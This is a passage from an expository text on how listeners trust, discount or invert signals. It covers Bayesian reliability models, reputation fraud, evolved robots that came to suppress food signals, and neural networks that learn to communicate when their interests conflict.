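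After three periods of perfect conduct, the board still assigns a probability of exactly one third to the candidate sharing its preferences. In the fourth period, a candidate of the other type defects with probability one half, so good conduct raises the board's belief to one half. In the last period, a candidate of that type defects for certain. It is reasonable for the board to appoint the candidate early on, since he serves it well in those periods, but it would be foolish to conclude that he will continue to do so.

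Bils, Judd and Smith (2024) describe the same order of events as typical of the literature, with the sender first building trust and then destroying it by exploiting it. Jøsang and Ismail recount a real case in which three men tried to sell a fake painting on eBay for $135,805. Two of them had earned good ratings, partly through honest sales and partly by rating each other. The buyer became suspicious just before paying.

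Jøsang and Ismail suggest giving more weight to feedback from more valuable transactions. A large fraud then counts heavily after it happens, but until then a seller with 40 honest $10 sales still has a perfect record. A listener can get more protection by weighting each past sale by its value as a fraction of the present sale. Forty $10 sales total $400, or about 0.003 of a $135,805 sale. Counted in the beta formula as 0.003 of a true report, they leave the estimate at 0.50, where it started. The rule is crude and unfair to honest sellers making their first large sale, but small sales are weak evidence of how a seller will behave in a large one.

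A listener who watches for bias can also make an honest sender less truthful. In Morris's model, an adviser reports either 0 or 1. She wants what the listener wants, but the listener suspects she is biased towards 1. Biased advisers say "1" more often, so saying it damages her reputation even when it turns out to be correct. An honest adviser who wants the listener to heed her later may therefore say "0" when she believes 1. If she cares enough about her reputation, her advice conveys no information.

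In the last period of Morris's model, when reputation no longer matters, the listener can discount one message and not the other. Suppose the adviser's private information is correct 90% of the time, and the listener thinks she is equally likely to be honest or biased. A biased adviser always says "1". On hearing "0", the listener knows that the adviser is honest and gives state 0 a probability of 90%. On hearing "1", the listener gives state 1 a probability of only 63%, so a single reliability score for this adviser would be too low for "0" and too high for "1".

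### Sources judged worse than chance

Some systems discount distrusted senders without ever inverting their signals. Under Jøsang and Ismail's rule for second-hand opinions, a listener who distrusts an adviser moves the adviser's opinion towards "don't know" but never reverses it, however strong the distrust. The beta distribution itself does not impose this limit, since it allows a reliability anywhere from 0 to 1.

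Starting from a uniform distribution over a sender's accuracy can make a listener invert far too soon. A single false report lowers the estimated accuracy to one third. If both answers to the next question are equally likely beforehand, the listener should already do the opposite of what the sender says. This happens because the uniform distribution assumes that senders who are mostly wrong are as common as senders who are mostly right. Suppose instead that 99 senders in 100 are right 90% of the time, and the other one is wrong 90% of the time. After two false reports from a new sender, the next report still has a 54% chance of being true. After three, the chance falls to 20%, and inversion is justified.

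The philosopher Erik Olsson uses a Bayesian model in which listeners often have no outcomes to check. Each listener has a belief c that some claim is true and a separate distribution over a source's reliability, with mean τ. When the source asserts the claim, the new belief is

cτ ÷ (cτ + (1 − c)(1 − τ))

If τ, the listener's trust in a source, is below one half, the source's assertion lowers the listener's belief in the claim. The listener also uses its own belief to judge the source, so τ rises when the source says something the listener finds likely and falls when it says something the listener finds unlikely. A listener whose belief is wrong can therefore lose trust in a source for telling the truth.

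Suppose the claim is true, but the listener gives it only a 10% chance. The listener starts out mildly trusting, as if it had already seen the source make one true report. The source then asserts the claim five times, each time after a new observation.

| Assertions heard | Expected reliability | Belief in the claim | Belief if the listener links claim and source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.67 | 10% | 10% |
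| 1 | 0.55 | 18% | 18% |
| 2 | 0.47 | 21% | 25% |
| 3 | 0.41 | 19% | 31% |
| 4 | 0.36 | 14% | 36% |
| 5 | 0.31 | 8% | 40% |

The first two assertions raise the listener's belief in the claim but lower its trust in the source below one half. From then on, the listener treats each true assertion as evidence against the claim. After five assertions, it is further from the truth than when it started and believes the honest source usually lies.

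The last column shows that the wrong starting belief isn't enough to cause this. Either the claim is true and the source is reliable, or the claim is false and the source is unreliable. For a listener who keeps these two explanations together, each new assertion somewhat favors the first, and after nine assertions the listener thinks the claim is more likely true than false. A listener who stores one number for the claim and a separate distribution for the source loses the link between the two. It then treats its low trust in the source as independent evidence about the claim, although that trust fell only because of its belief about the claim. Separate storage is much simpler, though, and a listener with many sources and many claims may have little choice.

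Linking them doesn't help if the listener is certain of its mistakes. Suppose the listener scores a source on ten questions and is sure of its own answers, but eight of those answers are wrong. If the source is right every time, they agree on only two questions. The beta formula then gives the source a reliability of 3/12, or 0.25, so on the next question the listener will act on the opposite of a correct report.

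More generally, suppose a source is right with probability q on two-way questions, the answers the listener uses for scoring are right with probability k, and their mistakes are independent. They agree with probability

qk + (1 − q)(1 − k)

With q = 0.9 and k = 0.3, the source agrees with the listener's own answers only 34% of the time, so the listener inverts a good source. A source that is right only 10% of the time would agree with those answers 66% of the time, and the listener would trust it. Inverting a source is therefore only as sound as the answers the listener uses to judge it. k is close to 1 when the listener can check outcomes for itself, such as whether the food was there, but may not be when it relies on prior opinions.

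The philosophers Cailin O'Connor and James Owen Weatherall model a similar distrust among scientists. The scientists test which of two actions works better and share their results, but each gives less weight to results from colleagues whose beliefs are further from their own. In one version of the model, they ignore colleagues whose beliefs are too distant, and in another, such colleagues' results push their beliefs in the opposite direction. Lasting disagreement can develop in both versions, even though nobody lies. Because the distrust depends on the distance between beliefs and not on a colleague's record of being right, good evidence from the other camp cannot restore trust.

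### Comparing one sender with another

A listener with two senders can check one against the other, but can't settle a disagreement between them without some reason to trust one more. In *A Reputation Game Simulation* (Enßlin, Kainz and Bœhm, 2022), agents talk in pairs about how honest each agent is, and each agent keeps a beta distribution for every other. The listeners range from "deaf" and uncritical to critical and "smart". An ordinary listener weighs the speaker's reputation and how well the message fits what it already believes. A speaker who lies also has a chance, usually 10%, of "blushing", which gives the lie away.

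Liars can exploit a listener who judges messages by how well they fit what the listener already believes. They keep track of those beliefs and send back a slightly altered version. An honest speaker with surprising news can then look more suspicious than a liar who stays close to the listener's opinions. Enßlin and colleagues find that echo chambers and self-deception emerge in the groups they model.

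Comparing records does not help when neither sender ever says anything false. *Timely Persuasion with Opposing Senders* (Gundogan and Bastopcu, 2026) models two senders who watch something that switches between states 0 and 1. One wants the listener to believe the state is 1, and the other wants it to believe the state is 0. Both report only the truth, but they choose how quickly to report each state. The listener either keeps believing the latest report or ignores both senders and always assumes 0. The first sender can report 1 promptly and leave the listener's information out of date when the state returns to 0, but it must still report 0 often enough to make the reports worth following.

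The opposing sender can hurt its own cause by reporting some of the 0s, because the first sender no longer has to report them and can use more of its limited reporting capacity on 1s. For example, suppose the state switches at an average rate of 1 in each direction, correct beliefs about state 0 matter 1.5 times as much to the listener as correct beliefs about state 1, and the first sender's reporting rates for the two states can add up to 1. With no opposition, the listener believes the state is 1 half the time. This rises to 62.5% if the opposing sender reports 0s at a rate of 0.5, but falls to 40% if it reports them at a rate of 2.

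The opposing sender therefore does best either to stay silent or to use its full capacity. The listener gains from having two senders only if the opposing sender uses its full capacity. If one sender controlled the combined capacity, it would report just enough 0s to keep the listener's attention, and the listener would do no better than if it ignored every report. A reliability score would be 1 for both senders in all of these cases.

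## Robots that evolved to signal and to doubt signals

The models described so far specify in advance which messages a sender can use and what they mean at the start. Researchers in Lausanne, Switzerland, instead ran a series of experiments in which they gave simulated robots a blue light with no assigned meaning and bred the robots that foraged best. Selection alone determined whether the light came to mean anything and whether other robots responded to it. Floreano, Mitri and colleagues reported the first results in *Evolutionary Conditions for the Emergence of Communication in Robots* (2007).

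### The arena, the robots and their genes

Ten robots start at random positions in a square arena, three metres on each side, with a food source near one corner and a poison source near the opposite one. Both sources glow red, so they look the same from a distance. A robot can tell them apart only by driving over the paper disc under each source, which is grey for food and black for poison. A trial lasts one minute, or 1,200 steps. A robot gains a point for every step it spends at the food and loses one for every step at the poison.

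Each robot also has a camera with an all-round view and a ring that can light up blue. Lighting up carries no direct penalty, but a robot that draws others to the food may lose its own place, because only eight of the ten robots fit around the food and they sometimes push each other away.

A neural network with about 30 connections controls each robot. Its main inputs are the floor readings for food and poison and the amounts of red and blue light in each quarter of the camera's view. Every input connects directly to three outputs, which set the speeds of the left and right tracks and switch the blue light on or off. The robot's genome, a string of ones and zeros, encodes the strength of each connection as a number between −1 and 1.

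This simple network lets a listener trust, discount, ignore or invert a signal. The robot turns towards a blue light on its left if the light speeds up its right track, and away if the light speeds up its left track. Weaker connections make either response weaker, and a robot with connections close to zero ignores blue light.

Each robot's connections stay fixed throughout its life, and the robots look alike to each other, so no robot can learn to distrust another or keep a reputation score. Only the population adapts, as some genomes spread and others die out. Every robot both signals and listens, and a single genome controls both.

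A population has 100 groups of ten robots. The first generation has random genomes, so its robots drive and flash aimlessly. After each group has completed ten trials, the experimenters select a fifth of the robots and recombine and mutate their genomes to build the next generation. They continue for 500 generations and repeat each experiment 20 times from new random genomes. Each repetition is called a line.

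The robots evolved in a physics-based simulation. Mitri, Wischmann and colleagues (2012) estimate in *Using Robots to Understand Social Behavior* that one such experiment would have taken almost two years with physical robots, compared with less than a week on 40 computers. When the evolution was finished, the Lausanne team loaded evolved genomes into real robots, which behaved like the simulated ones.

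### Robots with shared interests agree on what blue means

Floreano and colleagues varied the robots' common interest in two ways. They made each group from either ten clones or ten unrelated robots, and they bred from either the best individual robots or all the members of the best groups.

| Group members | Which robots reproduce | Foraging with blue lights, compared with lights disabled |
|---|---|---|
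| Clones | All members of the best groups | Better |
| Clones | The best individuals | Better |
| Unrelated | All members of the best groups | Better |
| Unrelated | The best individuals | Worse |

A robot that gives up its place to a clone loses nothing genetically, because the clone carries the same genome. A robot in a group of unrelated robots can benefit from helping them if the whole group reproduces together. In the bottom row, neither condition holds, and a robot does best by feeding while others search.

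In the top row, two signalling systems evolved. In 12 of the 20 lines, robots lit up mainly near the food, and in all 12 they approached blue light. In the other eight, they lit up mainly near the poison, and in seven of these they avoided blue light. As in Lewis's signalling game, either convention works if senders and listeners share it, but robots that marked the poison scored about a quarter less than those that marked the food. Floreano and colleagues suggest that marking food works better because a robot can keep its light on for as long as it feeds, and others can see the light even when the crowd hides the food's red glow.

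None of the eight lines switched to the better convention in the last 200 generations. Changing only the signal or only the response made things worse. A robot that started marking food would have driven its clones away from the food, and one that started approaching blue would have ended up at the poison.

Weaker conventions were easier to replace. In the second and third rows of the table, robots that marked poison did so only 18% and 24% of the time, compared with 82% in the top row. Four of these lines later changed to marking food, three with clones and one with unrelated robots. The close match between signals and responses in the other lines suggests that the listeners changed too. If so, they came to approach a light they had once avoided. These would be the clearest reversals of a signal's meaning in the Lausanne experiments, and they happened where the robots had reason to cooperate,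 not in response to deception.

### Unrelated robots signal away from the food, but others still approach

In the bottom row of the table, the robots in all 20 lines tended to light up far from the food, which Floreano and colleagues called deceptive signalling. In 17 of the 20 lines, listeners still tended to approach blue, although one might expect them to avoid it.

In a supplement, Floreano and colleagues describe how they measured whether robots tended to approach or avoid blue light. They placed a robot half a metre from a stationary robot with its blue light on and checked after ten steps, or half a second, whether the robot had moved closer or further away. A population's score is the share of tests in which robots moved closer minus the share in which they moved away. A population can therefore have a positive score even if many of its robots avoid blue.

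Floreano and colleagues proposed a historical explanation. Early robots flashed at random, but those that found the food stayed there, so more blue light came from near the food than from elsewhere. Robots that approached blue therefore found food sooner, and their genomes spread. Lighting up away from the food would have evolved later, to exploit this attraction. In support, they note that attraction to blue declined significantly over the last 200 generations.

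On this account, blue light began as a cue, something that informs others without having evolved to do so. *The evolution of information suppression in communicating robots with conflicting interests* (Mitri, Floreano and Keller, 2009) tested the idea by following unrelated, individually selected robots generation by generation. In one experiment the robots' lights came on at random half the time, while in the other, lighting up could evolve as before.

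### Measuring what the light gives away

To measure how well blue light indicated the direction of the food, Mitri and colleagues divided each robot's view into four quarters. At every step until the robot reached the food, they ranked the quarters from the most blue light to the least and noted which one contained the food. If p₁ is the share of steps in which the food was in the bluest quarter, p₂ the share in which it was in the second bluest, and so on, the uncertainty that remains is the entropy

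H = −(p₁ ln p₁ + p₂ ln p₂ + p₃ ln p₃ + p₄ ln p₄)

The natural logarithm makes the maximum ln 4, or about 1.39, which applies when the food is equally often in each quarter. The information index is

I = (1.39 − H) ÷ 1.39

An index of 0 means that blue light reveals nothing about the direction of the food, and an index of 1 means that it always reveals the direction. Blue light can still be a useful guide when the index is low. If the food is in the bluest quarter 52% of the time and in each of the other three 16% of the time, the index is only 0.12, but a robot that always drove towards the most blue light would choose the correct quarter about twice as often as by chance.

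Like the measures of information in the signalling game, the index doesn't distinguish an honest signal from a consistently false one. If the food were never in the bluest quarter and equally often in the other three, the index would be 0.21. A listener could use such a light by avoiding it, though this would rule out only one direction in four. The index could therefore have stayed high if the robots had evolved to lie consistently. When it falls towards zero, senders are hiding information rather than lying consistently.

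With random lights, the index rose quickly as the robots became better at finding the food and staying there. By generation 10, they significantly favoured approaching blue, and they continued to do so for the rest of the experiment. A light that flashes at random can thus guide other robots, because the robots carrying it tend to gather at the food.

When lighting up could evolve, the index rose in the same way at first and then fell.

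| Generation | What changed |
|---|---|
| 16 | Information peaks at an index of 0.12 |
| 23 | From here on, information is significantly lower than with random lights |
| 36 | Attraction to blue stops rising and starts to fall |
| 46 | The steep fall in information ends |
| 53 | From here on, robots light up less near food than near poison |
| 200 | The main decline in attraction ends |

Senders adapted before listeners did. Blue light near the food attracted competitors, so robots that lit up there less often scored higher and left more descendants. Listeners' attraction to blue light kept rising for 20 generations after the information in the signals had peaked, and most of its decline came after that information had levelled off.

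Listeners were not necessarily making a mistake throughout the delay. At generation 20, blue light was less informative than at generation 16, but it still pointed to the food more often than chance. A robot slightly more attracted to the light than average could therefore still benefit. Attraction would stop rising only when it matched the light's value as a guide to food, which by then was falling.

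In both studies, listeners came to discount the signal, but the reported timing differs. Mitri and colleagues found the main decline between generations 36 and 200, while Floreano and colleagues reported a significant decline in the last 200 of their 500 generations. The timing is therefore less certain than the fact that listeners discounted the signal.

### Why neither side went all the way

Neither the information nor the attraction reached zero. Between generations 36 and 500, attraction averaged 0.06, so approaches outnumbered retreats by about six in every 100 tests. At the end, robots near the food still lit up around 12% of the time.

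According to Mitri and colleagues, this happens because each side's adaptation weakens the pressure on the other to adapt. When listeners respond strongly to blue, a robot that lights up at the food soon attracts competitors, to its disadvantage. As robots hide the food better, blue becomes less useful and listeners respond to it less. A robot that lights up at the food then attracts fewer competitors, so it has less to lose. Listeners likewise gain little from adjusting their response to a light that carries almost no information.

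Mutation continues to produce robots that light up near the food. Suppose it turns one silent robot in 100 into such a robot each generation, and lighting up reduces a robot's number of offspring by 10%. Mutation and selection then balance when 10% of robots light up. If listeners become half as responsive and the reduction in offspring falls to 5%, they balance at 20%. The additional light makes blue more informative, so selection again favours listeners that respond more strongly. Signalling and attraction can therefore settle at low levels instead of entering the cycle of sequential exploitation.

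Mutation destroyed information in the coin-toss model, but here it helps preserve some, because even random flashing indicates where the food is when the robots gather there.

For the same reason, blue light can indicate food even when feeding robots light up less often than others. Suppose three of ten robots are feeding and light up 12% of the time, while the other seven light up half the time. The food disc covers only 2.4% of the arena, so it still has about four times as much blue light per square metre as elsewhere, and listeners that approach a nearby blue light aren't necessarily being fooled.

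The direct evidence for weakening selection is modest. If the explanation is right, selection against lighting up near food should be stronger when listeners are more responsive. Mitri and colleagues found this relationship on average, but the correlation was only 0.13 and was significant in 11 of the 20 lines.

They also cut the rates of mutation and recombination a hundredfold after generation 250. Robots then lit up near the food 8% of the time instead of 12%, which supports the idea that mutation maintains some of the signalling. A drop of only a third seems small for such a large cut, but the lines also differed more from each other, with a standard deviation of 0.24 instead of 0.10. An average of 8% with such a large spread suggests that robots in most lines almost stopped lighting up near food, while those in one or two lines still did so often.

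The cut did not reduce the information in the light or the listeners' attraction to it. With fewer harmful mutations, the robots foraged better and crowded more closely around the food, which made up for their dimmer lights. A robot can switch off its light but must be at the food to feed, so dimming the lights did not remove the information given by where the robots gathered.

### A third of the robots avoided blue

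Individual robots often differed greatly from the average. Mitri and colleagues examined the 200,000 robots in the last ten generations of all 20 lines. Of these, 61.5% never lit up near the food, while 11.2% did so more than half the time. In the tests, most robots approached blue more often than they avoided it, but 32.6% did the opposite. Another 36.1% were more than twice as attracted to blue as the average robot.

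Discover's *To Win the Evolutionary Race, Robots Learn to Deceive* presents the avoidance as a strategy in which a few robots evolved to stay away from blue, on the principle that a flashing robot must be far from food. If so, these listeners had recognized the senders' deception and inverted the signal.

The robots that avoided blue look like one end of a broad spread around weak attraction, not a separate group with its own strategy. Responses averaged 0.05, with a standard deviation of 0.16. A bell curve with these values would put about 38% of robots below zero and another 38% above twice the average, not far from the observed 32.6% and 36.1%. A broad spread is expected when selection has almost stopped acting on a trait.

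Avoiding blue also brought no advantage. In *The Evolution of Communication in Robot Societies*, a doctoral thesis on the same experiments, Mitri (2009) compared each robot's response to blue with its score. Robots with a slight attraction of 0.09 had the highest average score, 0.29. Scores did not differ significantly across the range from a moderate avoidance of −0.29 to a moderate attraction of 0.37, which includes 97.7% of the robots. Outside that range, the average fell to 0.01. If blue had reliably meant "no food here", robots that strongly avoided it should have done well.

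The robots were capable of inversion. In seven of the eight lines of clones that marked poison, the population as a whole evolved to avoid blue, using the same kind of network. Avoidance spread because blue consistently marked the poison. Among the unrelated robots, blue was a weak and confusing guide, so a listener had little to gain from either approaching or avoiding it.

The best candidates for population-wide inversion are the three of 20 unrelated lines in which Floreano and colleagues did not find an overall attraction to blue. But under weak selection, a population's average attraction to blue can drift below zero by chance, so these lines do not establish inversion without evidence that their robots benefited from avoiding blue.

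Mitri's thesis also revises the description of the senders, concluding that the robots concealed information by suppressing their lights and did not evolve to deceive each other. A listener can correct for consistent lies by inverting the signal, but cannot do this when the sender gives no signal.

### Reliability rises with relatedness

The first experiments compared only clones and strangers. *Relatedness influences signal reliability in evolving robots* (Mitri, Floreano and Keller, 2011) added three intermediate levels of relatedness. The researchers used groups of eight robots, with room for six at the food, and always bred from the best individuals. They defined relatedness as the probability that a robot receiving a signal is a clone of the sender. For example, in a group with seven clones and one stranger, 42 of the 56 possible pairings of sender and receiver are between clones, so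 relatedness is 0.75.

They ran 30 lines at each level and measured reliability with the information index, this time leaving out steps in which a robot saw no blue light. Reliability rose with relatedness (correlation 0.58), as did foraging performance (0.64). Performance stopped improving significantly above a relatedness of 0.75, so one stranger in a group of eight did little harm. When they made the robots blind to blue, performance no longer depended significantly on relatedness, which indicates that communication caused the improvement.

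Robots with more relatives in their group lit up more near the food and less near the poison or elsewhere. This result resembles the smooth relationship between common interest and communication in Martínez and Godfrey-Smith's simulations, although those used abstract payoffs and had no arena, bodies or crowds.

The total amount of signalling didn't vary significantly with relatedness, so an observer who counted flashes without checking where they came from could not have told clones from strangers. The amount was also a poor guide to reliability, since the lines that signalled most foraged best among clones but worst among strangers.

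Mitri and colleagues repeated the experiment, deducting 0.04 points from a robot for every step its light was on, and reliability still rose with relatedness. This is not surprising, because the penalty was the same for every robot, unlike the effort of earning a job qualification, which differs between applicants. The penalty therefore favored less signaling overall without specifically favoring signals near food.

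In groups of unrelated robots, those that could see blue foraged significantly worse than those that were blind to it. Mitri and colleagues attribute this to the sighted robots suppressing information. The lights of blind robots still indicated the food by accident, since no robot could exploit them and selection did not favour hiding them. This explains why the sighted robots' lights were less reliable, but not fully why those robots scored lower, because blind robots could not use the information that their companions gave away.

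In the earlier experiment, allowing unrelated robots to use blue light reduced performance by 4.7%. The thesis attributes this loss to the 2.3% of robots with extreme responses to blue, which scored almost nothing. These robots seem to account for only about half of the loss, because the overall average would have risen by only about 2% if they had scored 0.29 like the best of the others.

Some of the remainder may come from errors too small to detect individually. A mutation in the connections from the blue sensors can send a sighted robot in the wrong direction but has no effect on a robot that never sees blue. An ideal listener would never do worse by receiving a worthless signal, because it could always ignore it. Real listeners have to maintain the ability to ignore it, and these robots did not ignore it perfectly.

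### Later experiments with evolved signals

The 2011 study, which used smaller groups and a slightly different arena, confirmed that unrelated robots evolve unreliable signals, but it came from the same laboratory and used the same kind of simulation. Mitri, Wischmann and colleagues acknowledged in their 2012 review that biologists had tested hardly any of the hypotheses from robot models in living organisms. Later robot experiments have mostly studied cooperative signalling, so it is unclear how far the results on conflict depend on the details of the Lausanne arena.

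*Historical contingency affects signaling strategies and competitive abilities in evolving populations* (Wischmann, Floreano and Keller, 2012) describes an experiment on groups of 20 cloned robots that had both a green and a blue light. The robots could detect the food only when they were on top of it. After 1,000 generations, all 20 populations used one colour to mark the food, and in nine of them the robots also used the other colour where there was no food. The one-signal and two-signal populations began to diverge within the first ten generations because of chance differences in their mutations. The difference persisted even though robots with one signal did better, spending 19.6% of the time on the food compared with 16.8% for those with two.

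Wischmann and colleagues then replaced half of each group with robots from another population. The robots could not evolve further, so they could not adapt to signals that might follow different conventions. Performance fell by 44% in the one-signal populations, which had done better before the mixing, but by only 16% in the two-signal populations, which now did better. Misread signals and competition for food both contributed to these losses, so the losses don't measure misplaced trust alone.

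A listener may also ignore a signal because it doesn't need the information. Montes-Gonzalez (2026), in *The value of information and the emergence of communication*, evolved pairs of simulated robots with identical genomes and a shared score. Each robot could send a one-bit signal, and its partner could tell where the signal came from. When Montes-Gonzalez added a compass that pointed to the food, signalling fell to zero by generation 90, although neither robot had any reason to deceive the other. This was a single run, but the robots performed exactly the same whether the signal was on, off or scrambled.

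Charterton, Borg and Ekárt (2026), in *Environmental requirements for the use of social information by artificial life agents*, found a similar result in simulated foragers that could see beacons showing how much energy other agents had. Agents that received information only about themselves and the nearest item reached the target score more often than those that also saw the beacons. The task was probably too easy to test the beacons fairly, because about a tenth of the successful runs without them succeeded in the first generation, before any selection.

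Montes-Gonzalez's three runs without a compass produced three different solutions with similar scores. In one, the robots signalled 96% of the time on the food and 1% elsewhere. In another, they never signalled, and each searched alone. In the third, they signalled almost constantly away from the food and slightly less on it, so that each could keep track of the other.

Montes-Gonzalez then disrupted the signals after evolution had ended. The robots that used the signal to mark food normally spent 59% of the time on the food. This fell to 46% when the signals were off, and to 35% when they arrived from random directions. The robots had evolved with an honest partner and could not change their response, so random directions harmed them more than silence. The food-marking robots that evolved in a larger arena showed the same pattern, with figures of 55%, 38% and 33%.

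The nearly constant signal gave a different result in the small arena. The robots' time on the food fell from 60% to 20% with random directions and to 10% with no signal. Montes-Gonzalez cautions that a network can come to depend on a nearly constant input for reasons unrelated to the information it carries. Removing a signal may therefore harm a listener even if the listener got little information from it.

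## Neural networks that learn to talk while their interests conflict

The Lausanne robots kept the same connections throughout their lives, so only the population could adapt. Machine-learning researchers usually train individual networks instead. They connect two networks by a channel that carries arbitrary symbols, reward each network for its result in a game, and check whether the symbols come to mean anything. They call this field emergent communication.

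### How two networks develop a code

In the food game, the sender's network takes the food's location as input and outputs a probability for each message, and a program then draws a message at random using those probabilities. The listener's network turns the message into a probability for each act in the same way. Both networks start with random connections, so the first messages and acts are close to random too. After each round, each network adjusts its connections. Several of the experiments below use a rule called REINFORCE:

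change in connections ∝ (reward − average reward) × ∇ log(probability of the choice made)

The last factor is the direction that makes the choice more likely. The network becomes more likely to repeat its choice after an unusually good reward and less likely after a bad one. Nobody tells the sender which message was right, and a good message gets no reward if the listener happens to respond wrongly.

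Two numbers show why this makes it hard to get started. Let s measure how much the message depends on the food, and r how much the act depends on the message:

s = P(A, if food is left) − P(A, if food is right)

r = P(go left, after A) − P(go left, after B)

Both run from −1 to 1. If the food is equally likely to be on either side, the listener finds it with probability

½ × (1 + r × s)

Raising r by a small amount therefore improves the listener's chances by s/2 times that amount, so the listener's incentive to pay attention is proportional to how much the sender already reveals. The sender's incentive to reveal information is also proportional to r. When r and s are both zero, neither network gains by changing, and untrained networks start close to that point.

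Networks that share a reward can start communicating by chance. If s and r both happen to become slightly positive, each slightly favours an increase in the other, and this effect strengthens as they grow, until the networks have a complete code. If both start slightly negative, the networks end up with the reverse code, which works just as well. When their interests are totally opposed, the listener moves r towards the sign of s while the sender moves s away from the sign of r, which produces the four-stage chase again.

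Many training programs also give each network a bonus for varying its choices, so that it keeps exploring. This bonus pulls s and r towards zero, much as mutation did in the coin-toss model. Between opponents, it turns the chase into a spiral that ends in babbling, and a large enough bonus can stop even networks with shared interests from learning to communicate. Joint learning can therefore collapse a channel without any successful deception, and once the listener ignores the channel, neither network gains by starting to use it again.

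The economists' terms have direct counterparts in neural networks that learn to communicate. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) matches a babbling equilibrium to a channel that the agents ignore, and the sender's bias in Crawford and Sobel's model to the gap between two reward functions.

### Selfish and prosocial negotiators

In *Emergent Communication through Negotiation* (Cao, Lazaridou and colleagues, 2018), two agents divided a pool of peppers, cherries and strawberries. Each pool held up to five of each item, and each agent had private values for them, from 0 to 10. The agents took turns proposing a division, and either could end the game by accepting the other's latest proposal. If they ran out of turns, both got nothing. The limit varied at random between 4 and 10 turns, because with a fixed limit one agent could wait and make a lopsided final offer that the other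 had to accept to get anything.

The experiment had two channels. The proposal channel showed the partner the proposed division, which was binding if the partner accepted it. The linguistic channel carried cheap talk, in strings of symbols with no initial meaning. When only the linguistic channel was open, agents still made proposals but could not see each other's, so they had to accept or refuse based on the symbols.

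Selfish agents earned the value of their own items, while prosocial agents earned the sum of both agents' values. The table gives the average total value they achieved, as a share of the maximum.

| Open channels | Selfish agents | Prosocial agents |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.77 | 0.95 |
| Symbols only | 0.75 | 0.99 |
| Symbols and visible proposals | 0.87 | 0.92 |

Selfish agents could bargain sensibly when they saw each other's proposals. In one game with five peppers, five cherries and a strawberry, agent A valued each pepper at 8 points, each cherry at 7 and the strawberry at 1, while agent B valued them at 8, 3 and 2. In its second offer, B proposed to take four peppers and one cherry, leaving the rest for A. This split would give B 35 points and A 37, out of a maximum combined score of 77.

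When the agents could exchange only symbols, the selfish ones mostly repeated a single symbol, and one agent or the other took everything. Cao and colleagues trained separate networks to guess the agents' private values from the messages. These networks guessed correctly 21% of the time for one selfish agent and 25% for the other, compared with 20% by chance. For prosocial agents, they were right 26% of the time for the agent that moved first and 81% for its partner. In the prosocial pair, one agent described its values and the other worked out the best division.

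Cao and colleagues took this as evidence that language needs cooperation to emerge. I think the experiment supports a narrower conclusion, that this game gave selfish agents almost nothing useful to tell each other. A partner that can't see a proposal can't make its acceptance depend on what the proposal contains. A selfish agent therefore does best to claim everything it values in every hidden proposal, whatever symbols it sends, and the selfish agents did so. A listener gains nothing by accepting such a proposal, so no message could help it decide when to accept.

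Cao and colleagues also cite Crawford and Sobel as predicting no communication once interests diverge by a finite amount, but that model allows vague messages when the conflict is mild. Their other suggestion, that the agents could not punish a liar later because they had no memory of earlier games, seems more promising.

In a further experiment, one agent trained with a community of ten partners, some selfish and some prosocial. In some runs, each partner had an identifying label. In one setting, a selfish agent's reward against prosocial partners rose from 0.81 to 0.96 of the maximum when it could tell partners apart. Its network grouped the partners by their reward scheme, which it could infer only from how they negotiated.

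However, the name tags did not encourage the agents to listen. The only community that used the symbols effectively had no tags. Cao and colleagues suspect that agents with tags could identify cooperative partners directly and so ignored their messages.

Language models avoid part of this problem because they start with a shared language. In *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard* (2026), free conversation raised the joint efficiency of language-model negotiators under competitive conditions from 18.0% to 63.2%. The game also gave them more to talk about, since both agents had reason to avoid claiming more than the supply between them. Without conversation, about four in five of the competitive rounds failed this way.

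### Conflict by degrees

In *Emergent Communication under Competition*, Noukhovitch, LaCroix and colleagues (2021) replaced the choice between selfish and prosocial rewards with a degree of conflict that can be adjusted. The sender sees its target, a random point on a circle. The listener's target is further round the circle by a fixed angle b, which sets the degree of conflict and can be anywhere from 0° to 180°. The listener sees only the sender's message and picks a point. Each side's loss is the angle between that point and its own target.

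Each network learned to reduce only its own loss. The sender chose among discrete symbols and learned by REINFORCE. The listener chose a continuous angle, so it could adjust its connections directly to reduce its error.

When the listener has no information, both the listener and the sender miss their targets by 90° on average. The next table shows what each loses if the sender reveals its target exactly.

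| Angle b | Sender's loss if listener picks its own target | Listener's loss if it picks its own target | Each side's loss if listener picks the midpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 0° | 0° | 0° |
| 60° | 60° | 0° | 30° |
| 90° | 90° | 0° | 45° |
| 120° | 120° | 0° | 60° |
| 180° | 180° | 0° | 90° |

Below 90°, the sender gains from revealing its target even if the listener acts only in its own interest. Above 90°, the sender does better to say nothing unless the listener compromises. A compromise still benefits both until 180°, where the two losses always add up to 180° and the conflict is total.

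In the experiments, communication weakened as b increased and disappeared at around 120°. The listener usually gained more than the sender, as expected when the listener makes the final choice and can shift it towards its own target. Any communication between 90° and 120° suggests that listeners were making concessions, or that senders had not yet learned to stop helping them.

The gradual decline resembles Martínez and Godfrey-Smith's curve for evolving populations. It also shows that selfish networks can learn to communicate, contrary to the earlier impression. When Noukhovitch and colleagues revisited the negotiation game, they found that communication emerged only if both agents benefited from it. Competing agents did communicate after a slight change to the game.

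They also separate communication from manipulation. Suppose b is 120° and the listener always goes to the sender's target. The messages completely determine what the listener does, but its loss is 120°, compared with 90° if it ignored them. This channel would score highly on a measure of how strongly messages affect acts, so in competitive games researchers also have to check who benefits.

### Messages that nobody listens to

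*On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication* (Lowe, Foerster and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes two things that a working channel needs. Positive signalling means that an agent's messages depend on what it sees or is about to do. Positive listening means that another agent's behaviour depends on those messages. In the food game, signalling corresponds to a nonzero s and listening to a nonzero r. Most of the measures in use in 2019 detected only signalling.

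Lowe and colleagues trained pairs of agents on games with random payoffs. Both agents saw the full table of payoffs, exchanged messages, and then acted at the same time. The usual measure, speaker consistency, is the mutual information between an agent's message and its own next action. Speaker consistency was well above zero, and in the smallest games one agent seemed to announce its moves clearly.

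Lowe and colleagues then repeated the training but replaced every message with a random one before it arrived. The random messages carried no information, yet the senders' consistency hardly changed.

| Training condition | 2 acts each | 4 acts each | 8 acts each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal messages | 0.20 | 0.51 | 0.54 |
| Scrambled messages | 0.20 | 0.49 | 0.60 |
| Separate network for messages | 0.03 | 0.12 | 0.02 |

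The bottom row explains most of the effect. Each agent normally used the same internal layers to choose its act and its message. Those layers learned to separate situations that called for different acts, so the messages also differed between those situations, even when the researchers did not train the message output. When acts and messages had separate networks, most of the correlation disappeared.

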